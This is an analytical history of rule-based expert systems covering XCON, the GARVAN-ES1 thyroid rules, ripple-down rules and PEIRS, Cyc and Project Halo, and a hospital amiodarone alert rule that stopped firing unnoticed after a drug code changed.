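Soloway and colleagues documented the old XCON's history, including its size and the share of rules that changed each year, but they could only predict whether the new version, which used RIME, would be easier to maintain. It was still being written in 1987, so there was no record of programmers changing it year after year to compare with the old program's. Bachant, a coauthor, worked at Digital, so the assessment was not independent. It is good evidence that people close to XCON thought its rules needed more structure, but not that RIME provided the right kind.

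### Incomprehensible rules or ordinary maintenance?

Readable rules may become incomprehensible when there are enough of them. McDermott could not trace all the possible sequences of 772 rules, and he found the knowledge base convoluted after less than a year of growth. A rule's effect depended on its exceptions, the active context and whatever earlier rules had left in working memory, none of which a reader could see in the rule itself. With 6,200 rules, a reader had many more places to look for them.

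XCON is an imperfect test of this idea, however. Outsiders found even single rules hard to read, so the number of rules cannot account for all of the trouble. The contexts also limited how many rules a maintainer had to consider at once. No one seems to have tested how well Digital's programmers could predict the effect of a change, or whether their predictions got worse as the program grew.

The other reading is that XCON had the usual maintenance problems of a large program. Digital kept introducing products that XCON had to handle. In 1980 it configured one model of computer, and by the time of Polit's article it configured all the VAX-11 systems and some other machines. Between June 1980 and November 1983, the number of component descriptions grew about thirteenfold, from 420 to 5,500, while the number of rules grew about fourfold. Any program that did the same job would have needed constant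 revision. Conventional programs also become convoluted when people add to them piece by piece, and programmers rewrite those too.

This explains why Digital had to change so many rules, but not fully why changing them became more difficult. New products would have kept the programmers busy even if each change had been easy. Digital evidently thought that the form of the rules was part of the problem, since it designed a new language for them. A fair comparison between rules and conventional code would need a conventional program of similar size that configured the same computers, but Digital's attempts to write one had failed before there was anything to maintain. McDermott thought that traditional tools could not have produced a working configurer nearly as quickly. He may well have been right, but a program that is quicker to build is not necessarily easier to maintain years later.

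Digital's team was still extending its configuration programs at the end of the decade, when *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* reviewed ten years of work on them. McDermott had decided early on to keep the facts about each component in a database, separate from the rules, which probably spared the maintainers a lot of work. A new disk drive that worked like the old ones might need only a new database entry. Later configurators such as PROSE put still more of their knowledge into product descriptions.

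## GARVAN-ES1 and the work of getting rules from experts and keeping them correct

Digital had to keep changing XCON's rules partly because it kept releasing new hardware. GARVAN-ES1 interpreted blood tests for thyroid disease at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney. Its maintainers were still correcting it after five years, even though the thyroid gland works the same way from one year to the next, and an expert system for a stable field should be easier to maintain once it is built.

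### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Stanford's researchers first ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck with DENDRAL. To fit the program into 64K of memory, they gave it only the chemistry they expected it to need, and new test cases kept revealing facts it lacked. They could put simple facts such as atomic weights in tables, but a specialist's judgment was much harder to get into a program.

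*Knowledge Engineering* describes three stages in building a knowledge base. First, the engineer and the specialist agree on a framework by naming the important concepts and working out how they are related. They can then fill in the rules fairly quickly. Finally, they meticulously test and refine the knowledge base. The first stage is the hardest because the engineer knows far less about the subject than the specialist. Specialists use simplified terms with beginners, and those terms are probably inadequate for hard problems.

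Birmingham and Klinker (1993) add in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* that experts often find it hard or even impossible to explain their own reasoning, and that knowledge keeps changing in many fields where people want expert systems.

At Stanford, the knowledge engineer usually made the changes to MYCIN's rules, which put one person in charge of keeping them consistent. The 1976 dispute over certainty factors showed that specialists sometimes needed to know how the program worked, contrary to what the group had assumed.

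The group tried to speed up the work with a program called TEIRESIAS, which modeled what MYCIN's rules on a subject usually contained and used that to suggest where the knowledge base was incomplete. Its builders considered the experiment highly successful, but the infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

### A thyroid rule in 1989

GARVAN-ES1 added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners interpret the numbers. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and that its builders maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) reports that they found it always needed "one further important addition". Menzies takes this as evidence that written knowledge may never reach a final form, even when the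 subject is stable.

*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989) lists about 220 numbered rules for the same task. It is almost certainly GARVAN-ES1's knowledge base, although the system's name does not appear in it. The task and dates match, and some of the sample-source codes look like abbreviations of St Vincent's Hospital, which housed the institute. Some rules also have the note "see ken" beside them, which may refer to K. Horn, the lead author of a 1985 article about GARVAN-ES1.

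Some physiology helps in reading the rules. The thyroid makes two hormones, T4 (thyroxine) and T3. The pituitary gland stimulates it with another hormone, TSH, and releases less TSH when the blood contains too much T4 and T3. An excess of thyroid hormone is called thyrotoxicosis. A specialist might tell a student that high T4 suggests thyrotoxicosis, unless the patient is taking thyroxine tablets. The listing's RULE(22310) makes roughly this point, but in far more detail. In shortened form, it reports thyrotoxicosis as a likely explanation if the patient fits any of four descriptions:

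1. T4 is clearly high, TSH is unmeasured, T3 is unmeasured or slightly low, and the doctor's notes mention no thyroid or pituitary problem, relevant treatment or surgery.
2. T4 is high, T3 is unmeasured, TSH is low or unmeasured, and the notes suggest an overactive thyroid or drugs to treat one.
3. T4 is clearly high, TSH is low and T3 is unmeasured.
4. T4 is high or borderline, TSH is low and T3 is unmeasured.

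The last three apply only if the notes do not suggest thyroxine treatment, surgery or a tumor. For all four, the total T4 and a test related to the proteins that carry it in the blood must not both be low. This condition was probably meant to exclude patients with low carrier proteins, because other rules have comments for them.

The real rule is harder to read than this summary because it uses shorthand, such as "utsh_vhft4", that other rules define. A reader has to look up several other rules to discover that the descriptions overlap. If the laboratory has run only one of its two tests for active T4, any patient with low TSH who fits the second or third description also fits the fourth. For those patients, it makes no difference whether the notes suggest an overactive thyroid, although the second description requires that they do.

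The listing also contains traces of old corrections. The condition that TSH is either undetectable or low appears more than 20 times, often under names that abbreviate only "undetectable". Someone probably added "low" throughout when the laboratory got a more sensitive test, so even this stable field changed somewhat. The rules that search doctors' notes for thyroxine also match "throxin" and "thryoxin", and the one for Graves' disease also matches "guaves" and "gaves". Another rule treats a woman aged 14 to 47 as pregnant if her sample came from one particular source, presumably a maternity hospital, which may have been reasonable in this laboratory but would be strange anywhere else.

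Some of the rules contain errors. One clause in RULE(10550) requires the same test to be both missing and normal, which is impossible. This does no harm, because the rule before it already covers the patients the clause was evidently meant for. Four other rules can never fire because they apply to patients who have a pattern called "sick_euthy" but do not have low T4, and the only two rules that identify this pattern both require low T4. Two of these four are among the five rules that someone marked "possibly wrong see ken".

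An advantage of readable rules is that a careful outsider can find these mistakes. But only the first is visible in a single rule, and the reader still has to check another rule to learn that it is harmless. The people who maintained the system every day had left such errors in place, perhaps because rules that never fire cause no complaints.

### What experts provide when asked for a rule

In 1990, Compton and Jansen traced GARVAN-ES1's maintenance problems to a misunderstanding about what experts do when they supply a rule. They argued that experts justify their decisions and never report how they reached them. These justifications vary with the context. They are "accurate and adequate" in the context where the expert gives them, but cause problems when someone uses them outside it.

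For example, a pathologist asked why a patient with thyrotoxicosis isn't healthy may point to the high T4. If a colleague suggests that the patient is taking thyroxine, the pathologist may answer that the notes mention no tablets. Both answers are good, but neither is a complete rule for diagnosing thyrotoxicosis. If an engineer turns the first answer into a general rule, the system will produce wrong comments for patients on thyroxine, and the engineer will have to add the second answer to the rule.

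Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules left out the medical reasons behind them. Compton and Jansen focused on a different omission, the alternatives the expert was arguing against. If they were right, longer interviews would not have produced a finished set of rules, because an expert cannot list every alternative in advance.

*Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, a later paper on the method that grew out of this work, bases the claim on observations of experts during maintenance. These observations are good evidence about how people correct rules, but "never" is probably too strong, because a technician following a written protocol can report the steps, and some experts must work partly in that way.

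The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, made a stronger claim in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow explicit rules, but those who become experts gradually stop. An expert recognizes a situation from long experience and sees what to do. When asked for rules, the expert falls back on those of a beginner, so a program built from those rules may become competent but will not match the expert.

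The Dreyfus brothers' claim is about how expertise works, whereas Compton and Jansen's is about what experts can tell other people. Even if the Dreyfus brothers were right about human experts, a program that follows rules might still reach the same conclusions in a different way. MYCIN's results in 1979 suggest that this is possible in a narrow field, at least when someone has already examined the patients and written up the findings.

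*Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines's 2000 defense of the field, describes an expert system that the drug company Eli Lilly installed to monitor its fermentation plant. Within a few weeks, Phil, the expert it was based on, was satisfied that it reliably drew the conclusions he would have drawn from the same data. It took over that part of his job, which saved him 40 hours a month, and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

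The account comes from Lilly's own staff and gives no error rate. Phil also made the comparison using the data the program received, so it leaves out anything he might have noticed by walking around the plant. Still, it is a reasonable counterexample to the idea that rule-based programs must fall short of experts at every real job. Phil and many of the plant's other experienced fermentation staff retired in 1993, which presumably left fewer people who could tell when the rules needed changing.

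Birmingham and Klinker defend knowledge engineering in another way, suggesting that experts can provide much better knowledge if a program prompts them with specific questions. Salt, one of the tools they review, helped build systems that configured elevators. It prompted the expert for a way to calculate each part of the design, then the constraints on that part, then a remedy if the design broke a constraint. Salt could detect missing or inconsistent answers because each piece of knowledge had a predefined role. But a programmer first had to define the general method for solving the problem, so the tool was useful only for tasks that fitted that method.

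### Ripple-down rules

Compton's group designed a method that needs only the kind of answer they thought experts could give. It is called ripple-down rules. When the system reaches a wrong conclusion, the correction works as follows:

1. The expert gives the right conclusion for the new case.
2. The system retrieves the case that had prompted someone to write the rule that has just erred.
3. The expert picks at least one feature that distinguishes the new case from the stored one.
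4. The system adds a rule with that feature as an exception to the rule that erred, and stores the new case with it.

In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule. The program starts from a default rule that always holds. In pathology the default is to make no comment, since most results are normal. If a rule's conditions hold, the program checks that rule's exceptions, and if they fail, it tries the next alternative. The last rule that held gives the conclusion.

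Richards illustrates the simplest version with five animals. The table shows one way the rules could develop if the animals arrived in the order frog, leopard, toad, tiger, panther.

| Rule | When the program tests it | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Croaks | Frog |
| 2 | If rule 1 fails | Has black spots | Leopard |
| 3 | If rule 1 holds | Has short back legs | Toad |
| 4 | If rule 2 fails | Has stripes | Tiger |
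| 5 | If rule 2 holds | Is black | Panther |

When the toad arrives, only rules 1 and 2 exist. The toad croaks, so rule 1 holds and the program answers "frog". It does not test rule 2, even though the toad has black spots. The expert corrects the answer, and the program shows the stored frog for comparison. The toad's description includes short back legs and black spots, which the frog's does not, so the expert can choose either feature or both. If the expert chooses the legs, the program adds rule 3 under rule 1. The program still classifies the frog correctly because rule 3 does not apply to it, and it never tests rule 3 on the leopard.

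Heckerman and Horvitz had shown that an uncertain rule rarely stays valid regardless of what else is known. Ripple-down rules do not have to be valid in every context, because each applies only to cases that reach its place in the tree. A rule's position also determines its precedence, so the system does not need a separate conflict resolution strategy like XCON's.

The comparison protects only the stored cases. If the expert had distinguished the toad by its black spots, the program would have classified every spotted frog as a toad, including any it had previously classified correctly. The system would not have stored those frogs, because it keeps a case only when the case leads to a new rule. The expert would have to notice the mistake the next time a spotted frog appeared and add another exception.

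A more general version of the method allows several conclusions for one case, such as "frog" and "amphibian" for the same animal. It can reach the same wrong conclusion by more than one path, and the expert may then have to correct each path. Richards reports that experts usually arrive at a precise enough rule after two or three cases, and that commercial versions add the repeated corrections automatically.

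### PEIRS and its successors

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on many kinds of laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book about the method, reports that a trainee pathologist built it. PEIRS had about 200 rules when it went into use and about 2,000 by the end. The laboratory issued around 500 reports a day. PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked its comments. It went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases or receive its comments.

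Members of the group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to other laboratories. Its customers' largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987. Pathologists typically take a minute or two to add a rule. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. Richards writes that the time per rule does not depend on the size of the knowledge base.

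These figures come from people with an interest in the method. According to the appendix, Compton owns a small share of the company. Adding a rule takes only a minute or two because, as the appendix also explains, the pathologist has already noticed what is wrong and which features of the case show it. That time therefore excludes the most expert part of the work. Pathology laboratories don't have to pay extra for that part because their specialists read many reports anyway. A company that had to hire someone to look for mistakes would find ripple-down rules much more expensive.

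A pathologist checked every comment from PEIRS, which made it reasonably safe even while many of its rules were missing. Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers now issue more than 80% of their patient-specific reports without human validation. Skipping validation saves most of the labor, but it also removes the person who would have noticed a wrong comment and added an exception.

Researchers have tried to make the programs recognize unfamiliar cases themselves. Richards describes a version that recorded which values had occurred with each conclusion and warned the pathologist when a new case fell outside them. This addresses McCarthy's complaint that expert systems usually do not recognize their own limitations. But the warnings also required some common sense, since the program had to learn not to check whether a male patient was ovulating. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of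 their limits* points out that warnings also save people from writing rules for kinds of cases that hardly ever occur. The paper tests the idea on large data sets with a simulated expert, because human experts could not have judged so many cases. The simulation shows how the warnings behave, but not whether a busy pathologist would pay attention to them.

Some evidence also suggests that ripple-down rules can work beyond the cases used to build them. IBM researchers compared the rules with a commercial tool and two machine learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four performed similarly on addresses from the region used to develop them, but the rules did much better on addresses from all of India. According to the appendix, the rules may have reflected a person's understanding of what an address should look like. This fits Compton and Jansen's view of expertise, since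 a person justifying a correction draws on more than the examples in front of them.

### Easier to maintain, harder to read

Ripple-down rules are easy to add partly because the expert does not need to understand the rest of the tree. For the same reason, the finished tree can be difficult to understand. Rule 5 in the example reads "if it is black, then it is a panther", but its position in the tree means it applies only to animals that do not croak and have black spots. Croaking is part of the definition only because the expert saw a frog first. If the animals had arrived in another order, the tree could have looked different and still given the same answers.

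With 2,000 rules, the tree largely records the order in which a pathologist met awkward cases. Mistakes also stay in the tree, because the expert covers them with exceptions instead of removing them. If an expert using the simple version decided to report each animal's class as well as its name, all five rules would need an exception, doubling the size of the tree.

Unlike a rule in MYCIN or XCON, though, a ripple-down rule comes with the case that prompted it, so a puzzled reader can at least see what the expert was looking at. Some people also find it natural to write rules with exceptions. Gaines cites an early project to encode an oil company's procedures manual, in which this turned out to be the most natural form for the manual's constraints.

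Nested ripple-down rules were one attempt to make the trees more orderly. They let an expert define a concept once and use it in many other rules, much as GARVAN-ES1 used its shorthand for high T4. Readers then have fewer ideas to keep in mind, which makes the rule base easier to understand as a whole. But according to Richards, maintenance became harder again, because changing one concept could alter others that depended on it. A correction could therefore affect rules that nobody meant to change.

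Richards tried leaving the tree unchanged and having a program compute a hierarchy of concepts from it. The hierarchy gives the reader an overview without adding connections that could cause trouble later, but it can include only distinctions that the experts happened to make. It therefore does not supply the medical reasons that Clancey had found missing from MYCIN.

### Having language models write the rules

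In 2026, King proposed having language models translate scientific papers into formal statements. This is meant to speed up writing rules, which has traditionally been the bottleneck. If it works, a model could produce more rules in an afternoon than MYCIN's builders wrote in years.

The experience with PEIRS suggests that having a model draft rules would save less expert time than one might hope. When a pathologist can write a rule in a minute or two, most of the work is in judging cases. Someone would still have to judge every rule the model drafted, without the cases that would show what each rule is for. Compton and Jansen's objection would also still apply, because the reasons given in a paper are adequate for its readers and its patients, and a translation may be faithful to the text but lose that context.

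Running rules against cases is probably a better way to check them than reading them. Menzies describes a program called QMOD, later HT4, that tested whether published theories about how the nervous system and the glands interact could explain known observations. It found errors that nobody had noticed, although the theories made explicit claims and experts in the field had refereed them for international journals. Surprisingly, it found the errors using the data that had been published in support of the theories.

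Human review of a model's work can also make the result worse. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, favor explicit symbols as a common language for people and AI systems, but they cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decisions than in creative work, and when the AI alone was better than the person alone. Probably few if any of those decisions were about whether to accept a drafted rule, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a specialist's approval makes a machine-written rule correct.

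A more promising approach would be to have the model supply two similar cases with every rule, one where the rule should apply and one where it should not. The specialist could then judge two cases instead of a general statement, which is much closer to what the pathologists who built PEIRS did.

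## Cyc and the attempt to cure brittleness with common-sense knowledge

Ripple-down rules handle unexpected cases one at a time, after an expert has noticed a mistake. Douglas Lenat wanted programs to work out exceptions for themselves. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form that a computer could reason with. The project later moved to a company, Cycorp. Cyc is the most ambitious attempt to cure brittleness by adding knowledge.

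### The hypothesis

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) took their definition of brittleness from McCarthy. When people's specialist knowledge does not fit a situation, they fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with another field. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy in a war and try to contain it. An expert system can do neither, so Lenat and his colleagues planned a large store of general knowledge that many programs could share. They expected it to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck too, because someone adding a new concept could copy a similar one and edit the differences.

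Their main example is a medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. The program has no information about what doctors, patients or interviews are, so it would work the same way if the rule were written to infer "F002(B,C)" from "F083(A,B,C)". Lenat and colleagues called this a "knowledge illusion", because the rule makes sense only to people who already know what its terms mean. Their point is also a reason not to trust a rule just because it is readable, since a physician who reads it supplies the common sense and may not notice that the program has none.

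They wanted Cyc to find the exceptions to this rule in four steps:

1. The expert tells Cyc that asking something in a medical interview is a kind of querying.
2. Cyc finds that querying involves communicating and remembering.
3. It looks up what these require. The listener has to understand the message, the speaker has to want to convey it, and the memory has to be accurate.
4. It negates each requirement to get an exception. The patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly.

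Nobody has to think of these exceptions for this rule, because they follow from general facts about communication and memory. The same method produces unlikely exceptions, such as the doctor not wanting to know the answer. To dismiss those, Cyc would need further knowledge, for example that doctors provide a service to patients.

Two years later, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, wrote a broader manifesto. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff, and a person's to a wider plateau with a gentler slope at its edge. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles, because nothing in its rules would prevent that diagnosis. Lenat and Feigenbaum called their remedy the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that intelligent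 behavior in unexpected situations often requires falling back on general knowledge or drawing analogies with distant fields. They admitted that they had less hard evidence for this hypothesis than for their claim that expertise depends on specific knowledge, which they called a principle.

### What the builders predicted

The team planned to start with about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, entering what each article stated and, more importantly, what its author assumed readers already knew. One of their test passages was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To understand it, a reader must realize that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. That depends on knowing that news of famous people travels and that people cannot react to events they have not heard about.

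| Year | Prediction | Expected date or cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | After the first 400 articles, a larger staff enters the other 30,000 or so | 1988–93, about 150 person-years |
| 1985 | Many expert systems connect to Cyc, and products follow | Mid to late 1990s |
| 1987 | A knowledge base of under a million frames significantly improves performance | About 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade |
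| 1987 | The program learns mainly by reading and reaches human breadth and depth | About a decade after the hand-entry stage, possibly before 2000 |

In the fall of 1985, each new article entered into Cyc still required dozens of new common-sense frames, each a record of the system's information about one concept. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles once they had entered a few thousand.

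Hand entry produced a very large knowledge base. Lenat (1995) reported that about a hundred person-years of work had yielded some 100,000 concepts and a million axioms. But reading never replaced hand entry as planned. The best recent figures, from *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), are tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years of work, which is ten times the labor estimated in 1987. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), an essay based on archival research, puts the cost at $200 million. The size of the knowledge base is harder to compare with the prediction than the labor is, because assertions and frames are different units.

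### Assertions, microtheories and 1,100 reasoners

Cyc began with frames and ordinary if-then rules. By the late 1980s its builders had moved to CycL, a logical language that can express statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc reasons with an example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The knowledge base contains assertions like these:

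- A person's daughter is one of their children, and people love their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the assertions until it reaches a contradiction. It then concludes that the person is smiling, and its steps serve as the explanation. The logic is valid, but the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, because people do not always love their children or smile when happy.

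Each assertion belongs to one or more contexts, which Cyc's builders call microtheories. Two microtheories may contradict each other. Standing up to cheer is appropriate at a football game but not in a lecture, and who is king of Sweden depends on the year. When a new assertion conflicts with an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can then work out the contexts in which each holds. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that a knowledge base this broad did not need to be consistent throughout. They pointed out that physicists had made progress for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light.

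Reasoning over so many assertions in such an expressive language is extremely slow, so Cyc relies on specialized programs called reasoners. It had 20 of them in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains of locations and works out all the consequences in advance, so it can answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single lookup. Another solves quadratic equations. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat wrote in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had called on it and timed out. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only change they noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

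Someone who has learned CycL can inspect a single assertion about as easily as one of MYCIN's rules. Predicting what the whole system will conclude is much harder. Cyc may fail to reach a conclusion that follows logically from its assertions because none of its specialized reasoners finds it within the time allowed.

### Vaughan Pratt's visit

Few outsiders could try Cyc. One participant in a Usenet discussion (Goetz and Sandvik, 1994) said that it was free but required a nondisclosure agreement. He had asked for Cyc about seven months earlier but had never received the promised forms.

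Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in 1994 with his own questions, and his report hurt Cyc's reputation. In a later mailing-list thread, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, one contributor suggested that Pratt should create more objective measures of progress himself if he wanted them. Another replied that the report had been "a pretty big black eye" for the project, and thought it clear that half a million rules had not been enough to make Cyc useful for applying common sense. One visitor's questions are a small, informal sample, but they were a suitable test of the Breadth Hypothesis, which concerns situations that a system's builders did not foresee.

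### Project Halo

Project Halo, whose results appeared in 2004, was far more systematic. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise to build systems that could answer questions from Advanced Placement chemistry, a first-year college course that American students take in high school. The three teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a textbook. Vulcan then cut off their access to the systems and released 100 new questions. The teams translated these into their own formal languages by hand, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information.

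Three chemistry professors marked every answer twice, once for correctness and once for the quality of the justification. Most of the graders gave all three systems more than 40% of the marks for correctness. Vulcan estimated that this was worth about a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82. SRI finished slightly ahead of Ontoprise, which finished slightly ahead of Cycorp.

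| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on multiple choice | About 70% | About 70% | Slightly over 50% |
| Chemists who helped encode the textbook | 4 | None | None |
| Time for the whole exam | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

Cycorp lost some multiple-choice marks because, when its system could not find the right option, it tried to eliminate the wrong ones and sometimes returned several letters, which earned nothing. It did slightly better than the others on the longer quantitative questions. SRI clearly won the third part of the exam, where the organizers had expected Cycorp to do well because the questions went somewhat beyond the syllabus and required a little common sense. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the team could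 not show that the extra knowledge had helped.

The graders rarely found errors in Cyc's justifications but had great trouble reading them. Some were more than 16 pages long. One typical comment was that the calculations were correct "but once again buried". On the multiple-choice questions, all three graders preferred SRI's justifications and found Cyc's the least comprehensible. Cyc could turn any step into English automatically, so it reported trivial arithmetic along with the chemistry. SRI's explanations were easier to follow partly because its engineers had written text for each rule and chosen which steps to show.

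Halo is limited as a test of Cyc because it was mostly about chemistry and Cycorp entered a special version with only part of the full knowledge base. SRI may have led because it used chemists, and the other teams said afterwards that they would use subject specialists if they did it again. The result shows that a large stock of general knowledge does not necessarily help with a new subject, even when the people who built it apply it, but it does not show that common sense is useless.

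### Lenat and Marcus's defense

By 2023 Lenat was presenting Cyc as a remedy for the faults of language models. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of those models, argued that systems like ChatGPT produce plausible text that may be false, and cannot show where it came from. Cyc records every step of an argument and the source of every fact and rule in it, so a person can audit the result. According to Lenat and Marcus, even long arguments of this kind "can be both trustworthy and interpretable". Their examples of ChatGPT's mistakes, such as being unable to tell whether Romeo dies in the play, are now several years old, but their argument about sources does not depend on them.

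Like MYCIN's HOW command, an audit trail helps people find and correct a false premise. But Halo showed that a complete and accurate trail may be too long for a specialist to use, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. Long arguments are also less reliable when each step is only usually true. As a rough illustration, if each of 100 steps holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds only about 37% of the time, even though an auditor who checked the steps one by one might reasonably accept all of them.

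Cyc can look for arguments against a conclusion as well as for it, which helps if the relevant objection is in the knowledge base. If the objection is missing, the audit trail will not show that, just as MYCIN's WHY command could not have shown the gap in its knowledge of cholera.

Lenat and Marcus accept some of this. They write that logic can lead to errors, especially over long chains of reasoning, and they propose that Cyc and a language model check each other. A conclusion from Cyc would be suspect if it resembled nothing anyone had ever written, as would a language model's claim with no logical argument behind it. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that readable reasoning is not enough to make a conclusion trustworthy.

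### Commercial use and recent criticism

Cyc found customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lucid, a company set up to sell applications of Cyc, was working with banks and helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the system was meant to explain why it selected each patient. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp still marketed Cyc as an alternative to machine learning, which it said could not explain its results. These descriptions are evidence that organizations wanted what Cyc offered, but they come from the sellers and do not show how often Cyc was wrong.

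Lenat died in 2023, and the project continues. Liu reports that Cycorp removed most of the public information about Cyc around 2015, when it turned to commercial work. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is "no evidence of its general intelligence". *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is less harsh. It raises the same concerns about language models as Lenat and Marcus, but calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp "lukewarm", possibly because the system is closed.

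In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) still want something like Cyc, but as a public collection of knowledge that people can examine and verify. They object that outsiders can get only a small fraction of Cyc's knowledge, through a version called OpenCyc. Their paper came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, many of whom work on representing knowledge explicitly and so were likely to favor the idea. Lenat said in 1995 that experience would decide how far a program can get without hand-written common sense, and Chaudhri and colleagues write that the field has still not settled the question.

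### Was brittleness only a shortage of knowledge?

Some of Halo's hardest questions suggest that relevant knowledge was not enough. One asked for the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. All three systems contained relevant knowledge but had no method for working out a difference, and all failed.

Another question concerned the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid. The usual shortcut gives about 7.4, which is slightly alkaline, but adding an acid to pure water cannot make it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that the water itself supplies. The systems had to say whether the answer was acceptable and, if not, why. None of the three could do this, which required a system to examine its own method and recognize that it did not apply. McCarthy had found that expert systems lacked this ability.

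Lenat and Feigenbaum could answer this kind of objection because they counted reasoning strategies as knowledge, which made a missing method one more gap to fill. That definition may be reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis very hard to refute, since almost any failure then counts as a lack of knowledge. Their prediction that a large enough knowledge base would begin to grow mainly by reading was easier to test, and it had not come true by 2023.

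The history of language models supports part of what Lenat believed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed "wholeheartedly" with him that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but treated how to encode it as a separate question. Neural networks have since absorbed such knowledge from huge amounts of text. Chaudhri and colleagues credit neural networks, knowledge graphs and other advances with much of the progress on tasks once planned for Cyc, including translation and understanding speech. Broad knowledge does seem to make programs more flexible, but for these tasks nobody had to write it by hand in logic. A person also cannot read the knowledge in a neural network.

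In 1985, Lenat and his colleagues described a more direct test, in which they planned to connect Cyc to existing expert systems and measure how much those systems improved. To measure brittleness, the test would need cases that the expert systems' builders had not foreseen, with outsiders choosing the cases and judging the answers. Halo came closest, but it did not compare Cycorp's system with a version that lacked the general knowledge.

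## Hospital alert rules that stopped working unnoticed

Most rule-based systems in daily use are far less ambitious than Cyc. Hospitals' electronic health record systems usually contain short if-then rules that remind clinicians to do something or warn them against it. These rules are a form of clinical decision support. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, a 2025 review, reports that most such support consists of rule-based expert systems that display alerts, and that the US government requires decision support in the record systems it certifies.

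A typical alert rule has a few conditions and one recommendation, without certainty factors or long chains of reasoning. Physicians had to supply MYCIN's data themselves, whereas an alert rule takes the patient's drugs, diagnoses and test results from the record, which stores them as codes. This saves clinicians time but makes the rule depend on codes that other people maintain.

### The amiodarone reminder

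Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but can harm the thyroid. According to *Automated Process for Monitoring of Amiodarone Treatment*, a 2025 paper, about 15% of patients have side effects in the first year and 50% during long-term treatment, most often in the thyroid and liver. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had a rule that amounted to this:

> If the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year and has had no TSH test in the past year, suggest one.

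*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how a reminder to order TSH tests for patients taking amiodarone failed. In November 2009 the record system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which kept checking for 40. Adam Wright discovered the fault in February 2013, when he happened to choose this reminder for a demonstration of the system. It did not appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for over a year and had never had a TSH test. Staff fixed the rule the next day.

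The fault stayed hidden for more than three years because its effects built up slowly. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the reminder still worked for them. Those who started later had the new code, but the rule would not have fired for them in their first year anyway. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as some patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it under the new code.

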